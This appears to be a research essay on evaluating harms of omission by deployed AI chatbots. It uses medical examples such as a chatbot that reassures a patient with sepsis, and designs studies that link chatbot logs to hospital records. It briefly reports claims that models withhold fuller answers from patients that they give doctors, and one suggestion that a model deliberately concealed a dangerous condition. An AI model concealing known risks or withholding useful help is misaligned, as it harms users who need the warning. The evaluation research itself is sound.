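Different language models may well make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

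The few recent attempts to use the method with AI have run into its limits. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a meaning-based classifier to find which of 2,000 prediction markets referred to African or Latin American countries. They found 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 91 after a small-sample correction. But the two detectors tended to find the same markets, so the true total is probably higher. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied the same corrected formula to a piece of AI-assisted work in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The formula gave a total of 12, which would mean that the second reviewer missed nothing, but there was no evidence for that because the reviewers had found no defects in common.

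A related method needs only one detector, run many times. If most of its findings turn up only once, many more probably remain to be found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach with samples from language models and notes that the estimate covers only what the same sampling process could still find. The estimate therefore excludes anything that every run would miss.

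An evaluator can make shared blind spots less likely by pairing detectors that use different information, such as a model that reads chats and a nurse who phones patients. The evaluator can also review a random sample of the cases that neither detector flagged. This review does not require the detectors to be independent, but the reviewer must be able to recognize a miss.

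## Against what baseline is missing help a harm?

A reviewer can recognize a miss only after deciding what should have happened. Ana, an invented patient, has fever, aches and tiredness. A chatbot tells her to rest and see a doctor if she feels worse. She has sepsis, goes to hospital two days later and suffers permanent kidney damage. Suppose patients like her have a 90% chance of full recovery if they arrive the same evening, 80% the next morning and 60% after two days.

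| Baseline | What would have happened | Chance of full recovery | Loss from the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Ana asks nobody and waits two days | 60% | None |
| The usual service | A nurse line sends half of such callers to hospital that evening | 75% | 15 points |
| A professional standard | A guideline calls for a blood test the next morning | 80% | 20 points |
| The best answer the model could give | Ana goes to hospital that evening | 90% | 30 points |
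| Another group's treatment | The chatbot tells men with the same symptoms to rest too | 60% | None |

The medical facts are the same in every row. The first two rows differ because Ana would have asked nobody, while most people with her symptoms would have called the nurse line.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A health service considering the chatbot needs to know what its patients would do without it, but that can change. If the nurse line closes because most callers now use the chatbot, the chatbot will look harmless compared with what remains. Engineers can compare replies with the best possible answer to find room for improvement, but by that measure the same reply becomes more harmful whenever the model becomes more capable. A professional standard suits questions of fault. Comparing groups can expose discrimination, but not a failure that affects everyone equally.

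Earlier studies used different baselines. MASAI compared AI-supported screening with two radiologists, NOHARM included an adviser who recommends nothing, and IatroBench compared answers to patients with answers to doctors. Evaluators should name the baseline before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one afterward that makes a product look good or bad.

Even when the baseline is "no AI", whether an AI does harm can depend on which costs and benefits are counted. In an example from *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), treatment helps 10% of patients a lot and 30% a little, and hurts the other 60%. An AI identifies the first group perfectly. Without the AI, the decision-maker pays for further investigation, which also finds some patients in the second group. With it, the decision-maker stops investigating and misses those patients, so the average gain from treatment falls by about 17.6%.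 The overall result still improves when the saved cost of investigation is included.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses two baselines: a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. It does not count failure to benefit as harm. That exclusion is hard to apply to Ana's case, because a more responsibly designed chatbot might have warned her.

### Harm compared with a default action

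Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what an agent did with a default action. For outcomes that can be listed, the definition is

h = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action is ā, y\* is an outcome it might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, averaged over all possible outcomes y\*. Outcomes that would have been no better count as zero.

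Suppose full recovery is worth 1 and anything else 0, and the default is to send Ana to hospital that evening. Of 100 patients like her who wait two days, 40 do not fully recover. If all 100 had gone that evening, 10 would not have fully recovered. Assuming that going early never makes anyone worse off, 30 of the 40 would have fully recovered if they had gone that evening. Once we know that Ana is one of the 40, the harm to her is therefore 30/40, or 0.75. Before anyone knows her outcome, the expected harm is 0.30, which matches the 30 points in the table. If the default is instead to tell her to rest, the harm is zero.

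The 0.75 assumes that no patient who recovers at home would have done worse in hospital. No trial can check this, because nobody can observe the same patient both waiting and going early. If the assumption is false, early care could have saved more than 30 of the 40.

Richens and colleagues apply the definition to a doctor who fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require. The default is to treat, so the doctor harms the patient. A bystander with no duty of care who also fails to give the treatment causes no harm, because the default is not to treat. In their example, the treatment would prevent the deaths of 30% of all patients, so the doctor's expected harm is 0.3 and the bystander's is zero.

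### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare, d, instead of a default action. An action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if some alternative action x′ and outcome o′ meet two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

For an action to harm someone, that person must end up below the default level, and the action must have caused that outcome instead of a better one. "Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse.

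The default separates harm from a failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default includes one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

They also describe a patient who dies because an AI system overlooked an operable brain tumor. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. But the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the hospital argues that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under a policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about d. Under the other definition, it is about whether the default action is to use the system or a human reader. Both formulas clarify what the parties disagree about, but neither settles the dispute.

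The definitions can give different answers when an agent follows standard practice. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the harm is zero when prescribing that drug is the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that an analyst can choose "no treatment" as the default instead. The same problem arises if rest is the standard advice for a fever. The ten people with sepsis in the earlier example suffered no harm of omission compared with that advice, but they did if the default level of welfare is full recovery and going to hospital would have saved them.

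The two definitions also differ on help that would have failed. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper who then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have killed the soldier. The officer's inaction did no harm under their definition. It did under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because their test for causation lets an analyst hold the second sniper's inaction fixed. Beckers and colleagues need this flexibility for cases such as a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. Richens and colleagues' answer is more useful for counting harms of omission, because an evaluator wants to know how many people a warning would have helped.

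*Quantifying Harm* (2022) calculates the size of a harm by subtracting u(o) from the lower of d and u(o′). An agent therefore does not cause additional harm by withholding help beyond what the person could expect.

### Counting people can give circular rankings

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to judging treatments by how many people each one leaves worse off. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing average welfare instead, which cannot rank treatments in a circle.

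The objection applies to counts that ignore how much worse off each person is. Richens and colleagues include the size of each loss and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average welfare. But treatments with the same average outcome can differ in the harm they cause. They describe two treatments with the same 80% recovery rate, one that never kills anyone and one that kills some patients who would have survived untreated. An evaluator comparing a chatbot with a nurse line should report the average difference first, since a trial can measure it directly, and label any count of individuals harmed as an estimate that depends on assumptions.

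### How many needless warnings is one missed emergency worth?

Penalizing every missed warning gives a developer a reason to warn everybody. Suppose a missed emergency costs M and a needless hospital visit costs N, and that going to hospital in time prevents the whole loss. For someone with a risk p of sepsis, staying home costs p × M on average and going costs (1 − p) × N. Sending the person is better when

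p > N ÷ (N + M)

Now suppose the chatbot can sort 1,000 people with fever into three groups by their risk of sepsis. Fifty have a 10% risk, 200 have a 1.5% risk, and the other 750 have a risk of about 0.27%. That makes five, three and two people with sepsis in the respective groups. A needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Who goes to hospital | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total cost if M = 20 | Total cost if M = 100 | Total cost if M = 1,000 |
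|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The highest-risk 50 | 5 | 45 | **145** | 545 | 5,045 |
| The highest-risk 250 | 2 | 242 | 282 | **442** | 2,242 |
| Everybody | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 | **990** |

If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is about 1%, and the best policy still misses two people. If it is 1,000 times as bad, everybody should go.

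The last column is less convincing in practice, because N would not stay at 1. If every chatbot user with a fever went to an emergency department, waiting times would grow and other patients would suffer. People who had made several needless visits might also ignore the next warning. An evaluator who reports both missed emergencies and needless visits lets readers decide how to weigh them, whereas a single combined score hides a value judgment about M.

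### Where the warning was lost

Ana's hospital record would look the same whether the model never produced a warning, the app cut the warning when it shortened the answer, she read the warning but stayed home, or the hospital turned her away. Suppose an evaluator traces 100 people with sepsis through these stages.

| Stage | People who get through | Lost at this stage | Extra people treated in time if only this stage were perfect |
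|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a warning | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| The product displays it | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| The user goes to hospital | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| The hospital treats them in time | 24 | 6 | 6 |

The model fails to warn 20 people, but fixing that failure alone would help only six, because most of the newly warned people would be lost at later stages. This assumes that they would behave like the people the model already warns.

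The 30 people who saw a warning and stayed home may not have been given clear advice. "See a doctor if you feel worse" is easier to put off than "go to hospital tonight", so the model's wording may explain why some of them stayed home. An evaluator could test this by randomly varying the wording and checking who seeks care. The evaluator also needs to record each stage separately, starting with the model's original answer and the text on the user's screen.

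*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies AI incidents, assigns responsibility based on who stood between the system's act and the person harmed. It never treats the harmed person as the human overseer. An organization counts as overseeing a decision only if a person reviews each case, so an employer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off does not qualify. Because this rule starts from an act, an evaluator applying it to an omission would first have to identify what the system did instead of helping, such as reassuring Ana.

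### Should a developer have a duty to help?

English negligence law generally does not require people to help others. In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had skidded on black ice warned other motorists until the police arrived. The police later left, taking their warning sign, and another driver died in a crash on the ice. The court ruled for the police, who had no reason to know about the first driver's warnings. But it accepted that someone can be liable for foreseeably stopping another person's warning or rescue.

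The UK Supreme Court decides whether a defendant made matters worse by asking what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. By that baseline, the chatbot did not make matters worse for Ana, who would otherwise have asked nobody. Someone the chatbot talked out of calling the nurse line would have a better argument.

Gringras, in *Defensive AI*, makes a similar case under US law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who voluntarily starts to help can be liable for doing so carelessly if the carelessness increases the risk of harm or if the person being helped relied on them. Gringras compares a reassuring chatbot to a department store that moved a sick woman to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but it had cut her off from others who might have called an ambulance.

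A patient may not have to prove that a warning would have saved them. In one case Gringras cites, a failure to diagnose cancer cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the court allowed a claim for the lost 14 percentage points. Gringras also argues that developers could easily provide fuller answers, since their models already give them to doctors.

The weak point in Gringras's argument is the claim that reassurance keeps people from seeking care. The claim is plausible, but *IatroBench*, the evidence Gringras relies on, did not measure what patients did next. It also does not establish Gringras's suggestion that a model recognized a dangerous condition and deliberately concealed it.

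A broad duty could also apply to every encyclopedia that leaves out a medical fact. Gringras replies that liability would cover only the help a company chose to give, and that a personal assessment of someone's symptoms differs from a list of links. That distinction is reasonable, but it could encourage companies to give vaguer answers or refuse health questions.

The debate over reporting dangerous users raises similar problems. Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) discusses a user whose account OpenAI suspended in June 2025 without telling the authorities. The following February, she killed eight people and herself in British Columbia. Many US states require therapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Lior favors a narrow version of that duty for AI companies. But violence is hard to predict, and with so many users, even careful monitoring would produce many false alarms.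 A broad duty might also lead companies to monitor less, so that they could say they did not know about a threat. Fortune (2026) points out that people can lose their accounts or have their private information sent to the authorities because of false alarms.

Responsibility may also fall on someone other than the model's developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group, discusses liability in its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. The maker of a specialized tool for reading scans may owe a duty, and a hospital could be liable for a fault in such a tool despite taking reasonable care. A user who ignores warnings may receive less compensation. The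 taskforce also says a professional may sometimes be negligent for not using AI, which would make the AI's performance part of the professional standard.

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, already lists failing to provide useful information as a direct cost. But letting users sue over every such failure would encourage developers to over-warn, because someone who goes to hospital needlessly is much less likely to sue than someone with untreated sepsis. A duty not to leave users worse off than they would have been without the chatbot is easier to defend. It would still cover false reassurance, and a court could judge it against what users would otherwise have done. However, it offers least to people like Ana, who had nobody else to ask.

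## How would a look-back study of a deployed chatbot work?

No published study appears to have linked conversations with a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT to later hospital admissions or deaths, but researchers have already tried most of the steps separately.

### What researchers have linked so far

The closest study took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before an appointment, then linked the chatbot's logs to the hospital's records. Patients used it before 17% of the visits for which they had access. The offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients with access were also 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital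 within two weeks, though chance could explain that difference.

The experiment shows that the linking works and that a chatbot's advice can change medical care. But everyone in it had already booked a doctor's appointment, on average about a day ahead, so it could not detect people whom a chatbot persuades to stay home. A patient who got worse and went to a different hospital would also count as not returning.

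*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 100 patients at a Boston clinic who told their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent care visit. Eight weeks later, the researchers read the patients' charts to find the final diagnosis, which AMIE had listed as a possibility in 90% of cases. The study had little chance of finding a missed emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care and a doctor watched every chat. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger study with the healthcare provider Included Health before the Boston study had reported its results.

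*Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* comes closer to looking back from a disease. It used Google search histories donated by 235 gynecology patients, 61 of whom had been diagnosed with cancer. The histories contained 519,048 health-related searches. Outside medicine, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked people's ChatGPT histories to their task records at Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

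### Choosing a pair and asking for consent

Suppose a research team wants to check whether a popular chatbot missed signs of stroke in its users. The team and its results are invented, but the obstacles come from real studies.

The team starts with a symptom-disease pair. For example, a user describes dizziness, the chatbot does not advise urgent care, and a hospital admits the user with a stroke within 30 days. The SPADE method was designed for hospital visits, but Liberman and Newman-Toker allow other events, such as a test or a prescription, to replace the visit, so a conversation can serve as the starting point.

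The study has to be limited to conversations about the user's own dizziness. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 46% to 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. If a woman asks about her father's dizziness and the team links the conversation to her hospital record, the team will miss any stroke he has.

Next, the team needs consent, and many people will refuse or drop out. The search-history study approached 844 women and ended with usable data from 235, or 28%. At that rate, a study of 200,000 people would have to invite about 720,000 who had described dizziness to the chatbot. Paying participants may help. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) paid people $5 to donate their ChatGPT conversations, which they obtained through their European right of access.

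People who agree may also differ from those who don't. When researchers emailed a survey about a mental health chatbot, 4.5% of its users completed it but only 0.7% of non-users did, according to *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026). A difference between two groups recruited this way could reflect who answered the email rather than the chatbot's effects.

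The team should ask for consent before anyone knows who will have a stroke. If it asks afterward, people who blame the chatbot for their stroke may be especially willing to take part, and people who died cannot consent. Suppose users who had a stroke soon after being reassured are twice as likely to consent as everyone else. The count of early strokes will then be about twice as high as it should be, and the excess will look just like missed diagnoses. Asking at sign-up avoids this problem, although the results still apply only to the kind of people who consent.

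To find someone's hospital record, the team also needs identifying details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants ran a program that removed names and email addresses from their histories before uploading them. This protects privacy but makes it much harder to link users to their hospital records, so the team would need to keep a separate, secured list that matches users to patients. The chatbot company or the users would also need to supply the logs.

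A chatbot run by a health system avoids much of this work. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT, which draws on patients' medical records, in March 2026 and had logged nearly 400 conversations by May, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). HealthTech Magazine (2026) reports that Hartford HealthCare plans to invite more than a million adults by the end of the year. But a second AI program checks whether conversations should go to a clinician, so a study's results might not apply to chatbots without this check.

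### Classifying the advice

A language model can sort the replies into those that advise urgent care, those that advise it only if something changes, and those that don't advise it. The team has to decide in advance how to count the conditional replies. Here the team counts "go to hospital if you feel worse" as not advising urgent care, because someone who follows that advice stays home for now.

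People then have to check the sorting. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one author label 100 messages by type of health question, and the labels matched the classifier's in 82% of cases. The same author checked the safety ratings by reading conversations that the AI judge had rated high-risk. The researchers acknowledge that this check cannot show how many risky replies the judge missed. The stroke team should therefore have clinicians read a random sample from every category, without telling them who later had a stroke.

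Even a small error rate could distort the result. Suppose the classifier puts 200,000 conversations in the "not advised" group, but in 5% of them the chatbot did advise urgent care. Those 10,000 people probably described more alarming symptoms. If 0.5% of them have a stroke within a month, they add 50 strokes to a group meant to contain only people who were not advised to seek urgent care. So the clinicians should also reread every conversation that was followed by a stroke, mixed with others so that they can't tell which is which.

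### Looking back, then forward

The team links the users' records to hospital admissions and the death register, but some links will fail. In *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke*, a study of Dutch telephone triage, researchers could find a final diagnosis for only 1,266 of 1,953 calls. If a third of all strokes are missing at random, an observed-to-expected ratio will stay the same, but the count of excess strokes will be a third too low.

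The team randomly splits its users into two halves. In the first half, it finds everyone who had a stroke and compares what they asked the chatbot in the month before the stroke with what they asked in an earlier month. Questions about dizziness are much more common just before the stroke. Users may also mention complaints that a hospital's diagnosis codes would not record.

The team uses the second half of the people to look forward, from conversations to later strokes. If it used the same people for both directions, it would find the same pairs of conversations and strokes, so agreement between the two would prove little. In this half, 200,000 people described dizziness and were not advised to seek urgent care. Within 30 days of their first such conversation, 120 of them were admitted with a stroke.

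To find the expected number of strokes, the team follows the same people for longer. Between days 91 and 360, these people have 360 strokes, or 40 per 30 days. Comparing people with themselves holds lasting traits, such as smoking and willingness to consent, constant. Heart attacks again serve as the negative control.

| Days after the conversation | Strokes | Expected | Heart attacks | Expected |
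|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 62 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8–14 | 27 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 15–21 | 17 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 22–30 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Total (before rounding) | 120 | 40 | 38 | 40 |

The team counts strokes on the day of the conversation separately, because some of those users may have been about to leave for the hospital anyway.

There are three times as many strokes as expected, an excess of 80, or 0.04% of the 200,000 people. The 95% interval for the excess is about 58 to 102, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Most of the extra strokes come in the first week while heart attacks stay at their usual level, the pattern missed strokes should produce. But with only 38 heart attacks, the control might not detect a rise of about a dozen.

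### What the 80 strokes mean

People ask a chatbot about dizziness because something already feels wrong, and for some of them the cause is a small stroke or a TIA. The excess suggests that around 80 people were ill when they asked and got no warning. It does not show that the chatbot made any of them worse off, because if they would otherwise have stayed home without asking anyone, the same strokes would have happened.

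Even a perfect warning would not have prevented all 80 strokes. Prompt treatment can prevent up to about 80% of early strokes after a TIA or minor stroke, which would be 64 of the 80 if everyone warned sought care. In *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, 14 of the 26 people told by the tool to go to an emergency department went. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a study of nearly 500 users in which about three in four followed the advice they received. A warning would therefore have prevented at most about 34 strokes at the first rate, or 48 at the second.

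The result is still useful to a developer, who can read the 120 conversations for warning signs that the chatbot ignored. Finding out whether the chatbot's advice caused harm requires a comparison with people who received different advice.

### Comparing chatbot users with nurse-line callers

A telephone helpline is one possible comparison for a deployed chatbot. In *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) linked recordings from Copenhagen's medical helpline to the Danish stroke registry. Of 344,030 calls in 2021, 757 concerned a stroke, and the call-takers recognized 52.7% of these. A program that classified the transcripts recognized 63.0% and raised fewer false alarms. The main result leaves out another 679 stroke calls from that year, nearly half of the total, because they had no diagnostic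 category on file.

Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in the Netherlands. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, they compared the urgency a triage system assigned to each call with what the patient's family doctor later recorded.

The stroke team could compare dizzy callers with dizzy chatbot users, but the two groups probably differ in age. In Copenhagen, 0.85% of calls from people aged 65 or over concerned a stroke, compared with 0.07% of calls from younger adults. If 20% of one service's users and 10% of another's are 65 or over, those figures give overall stroke rates of 0.23% and 0.15%. The first service's rate would be about 50% higher even if both gave identical advice. The team can adjust for age but not for everything else that leads someone to call a nurse instead of typing a question.

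The comparison should include everyone who reported dizziness, not just the people who were reassured. Otherwise, a helpline that sends every caller to hospital would appear to miss no strokes.

Stroke admissions alone are also a poor measure of whether advice helped. Good advice brings in some people with minor strokes who would otherwise have stayed home, so admissions could rise as care improves. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of triage tools for patients, notes that admissions and deaths also depend on later treatment, other illnesses and local admission practices. The team should therefore give more weight to fatal or disabling strokes and check that hospital care is similar in both groups.

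### Staggered releases

Companies often give a new model to some users before others. For example, one region might get a new version in March while another keeps the old one until June. If the order is unrelated to users' health, the release works as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that divides people into comparable groups.

| Fatal or disabling strokes within 30 days, per 100,000 people describing dizziness | February | April | Change |
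|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the new version from March | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Region with the old version until June | 31 | 29 | −2 |

The second region shows what would probably have happened without the release, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 strokes per 100,000 people. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, allows the regions to have different stroke rates but assumes that those rates would have changed by the same amount without the release.

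Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 5.6 million people in each region in each month. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI says about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT every week, so a large company may have enough conversations. Getting consent and hospital records for that many people would be much harder.

A release can also change many things at once, including how many people ask about dizziness and how they describe it, so the result applies to the whole release rather than to any one warning. If the new version attracts more worried but healthy users, the stroke rate will fall even if the advice is no better.

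Model changes complicate every other design because a study that lasts a year may cover several versions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of health conversations rated high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries they studied, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the later models harder questions, so the figures don't prove that the advice got worse. But a single average across all versions might not be accurate for any of them. The stroke team should record which version wrote each reply and report results separately for each version where there is enough data.

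### Randomly changing the warning

The most convincing test would randomly assign dizzy users to receive either the chatbot's current reply or a changed one. In the changed reply, the chatbot might ask whether the dizziness began suddenly and whether the person can walk straight, and tell people with warning signs to go to hospital immediately.

Running such a test in a live product is feasible. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 US adults using the Google Health app received one of three versions of a chatbot. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings, which is another reason to measure outcomes directly.

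The obstacle is the number of people the study would need. Suppose the changed reply would have prevented 34 of the 120 strokes among the 200,000 people in the example. A study would need about 280,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial. If it counted only fatal and disabling strokes, and these were half of the total, it would need about twice as many people.

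A smaller trial can test whether people act on the warning. If the changed reply raises the share who seek care the same day from 20% to 30%, about 290 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. The trial can't show that the extra visits prevent strokes.

Randomizing what the chatbot tells its users also requires far fewer people than randomizing access to it, because many people who are offered access don't use it. To estimate the effect on patients who used the chatbot, Chen and colleagues in effect divided the effect of the offer by the share who accepted it, which turned a 4.6-point fall in prescriptions into a 27-point fall. This assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who didn't use the chatbot. If only 17% accept, a study needs roughly 34 times as many people to detect the same effect on users as it would if everyone accepted.

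### Testing many pairs without raising false alarms

A company would want to monitor more than dizziness and stroke. Suppose it tests 1,000 symptom-disease pairs, of which 20 reflect real missed illness. If it detects all 20 and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, it will also get about 49 false signals from the other 980 pairs, so 71% of its signals will be false. Retesting every signal in a second group of users, as the stroke team does, would leave two or three false ones.

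Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose monitoring with explicit limits on such errors. They cite a review that found plans for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In their approach, the organization first chooses τ, the largest drop in performance it will tolerate. It then tests

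H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance afterward. An alarm means there is good evidence of a drop larger than τ, and a trivial change doesn't count. When many tests run at once, the organization can limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Some of the methods they recommend also remain valid if someone checks the results every week, which would otherwise produce more and more false alarms.

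The proposal excludes language models and argues that monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler programs that predict a diagnosis or a risk, largely because the true outcomes arrive late or never. With a chatbot, someone must also decide what each reply advised. But once the stroke team has its monthly counts, it can use the same tests.

### Proposals for an epidemiology of AI

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study AI as they study air pollution or diet, by measuring people's exposure and following their health. It distinguishes personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, from ambient exposure, such as an insurer using AI to decide someone's claim. Ambient exposure can harm people who have never used a chatbot, and studies of chatbot logs will miss them.

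They also object that company logs contain only users, which they compare to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. This objection doesn't affect the stroke team's first result, which compares users with themselves at a later date. It does apply to whether users are worse off than people who never asked. To study that, Parikh and colleagues recommend following groups that include non-users and using changes in a company's safety filters or in the law as natural experiments.

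*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording every exchange between a professional and an AI in eight fields, including the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, and whether the professional overrode it. A language model would also score how well the answer fits the relevant policy and the evidence. A common format would help researchers pool results from different hospitals and models, much as standardized laboratory tests made it possible to link cholesterol to heart disease.

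A small test has shown that the scoring model gives the same scores when run twice, but linking scores to outcomes is left for later work. Consistent scores may still miss omissions. For example, if official guidance recommends rest for mild dizziness, a chatbot reply that follows it could score well in all 120 cases that ended in a stroke. The format is also meant for professionals whose decisions someone can review, so it would need changes for members of the public asking on their own.

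Some people in the industry accept the general goal. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that monitoring could "ideally, and in the long term" extend to health outcomes. They warn that organizations keep their data separately, which may limit what anyone can learn. Their own framework relies on benchmarks, AI judges and expert reviewers.

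### A missed benefits deadline

The same approach could work outside medicine. Suppose people paste in a letter about renewing a welfare benefit and ask what it means. The chatbot explains the letter but doesn't mention that they have to return a form by a certain date. The study would then check the benefits agency's records for payments that stopped because the form never arrived.

The stroke team could estimate a background rate from the same people's later months, but a renewal deadline comes only once or twice a year, so researchers have to compare people who asked the chatbot with others who received the same letter. People who ask a chatbot may be more confused by official letters, or more conscientious, and either could affect whether they return the form. As a negative control, the researchers could count payments that stopped because a person's income had risen, since a reminder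 would not change that number.

Random assignment would be simpler here than in medicine. A random half of the replies could include a reminder to look for a deadline. Missed deadlines are also far more common than strokes. If 10% of people miss the deadline and the reminder cuts that to 8%, a trial would need only about 3,200 people in each group.

### Harms that are too slow or too diffuse

A look-back study works best when the harm is a distinct, recorded event that follows the conversation soon enough to stand out. Suppose the chatbot's reassurance led users with high blood pressure to put off seeing a doctor, causing the same 80 extra strokes among the 200,000 people, but over five years. About 2,430 strokes would be expected in that time anyway, and chance alone could move the count by nearly 100 in either direction. The study couldn't distinguish the extra 80 from chance variation,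 since they wouldn't cluster soon after the conversations.

Measuring slow harms requires a long study with a comparison group. Parikh and colleagues outline one that would follow teenagers without a history of depression for 12 months, measure their chatbot use from app logs, and record who becomes depressed. Even then, teenagers already prone to depression may be more likely to turn to chatbots, and the chatbot will probably change during the year.

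Diffuse harms are even harder to study because they can't be traced to a single conversation. If a chatbot gives women slightly less ambitious career advice than men, the effect might be slightly lower salaries years later across millions of people who also received advice from many other sources. An evaluator can compare the advice given to women and men, as in a paired audit, but linking one woman's conversation to her salary record would show almost nothing about how the advice affected her pay.

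## Who holds the records, and who can be made to share them?

A study that links AI outputs to later events needs records from several organizations, and few of them have to share what they hold.

| Record | Health chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the system produced | The developer | The employer, often on the software vendor's servers |
| What people then did | The user, and a clinic if they went to one | The employer |
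| What happened later | Hospitals, insurers and death registers | The employer for people it hired, other employers or tax offices for people it rejected |
| Age, sex and ethnicity | Partly the hospital | Often nobody |

An evaluator can't compare older and younger applicants if nobody recorded their ages. This has become a problem in a US lawsuit against the software company Workday.

### Medical records inside ChatGPT

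OpenAI has begun to hold both the health conversations and the medical records of some users. In July 2026 it launched a feature that lets US adults connect hospital records and phone health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If a user asks about dizziness and a hospital whose records they have connected later admits them with a stroke, OpenAI could have a record of both the conversation and the admission.

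The terms for this feature give outside researchers no access to the data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the company's purposes for using connected records, such as answering questions, preventing fraud and meeting legal obligations. The list does not include research, but the notice supplements a general privacy policy in which OpenAI has reserved the right to do its own research. Users can export their data and share it with third parties, so a study could recruit volunteers to provide their conversations and separately authorize a hospital to release their records.

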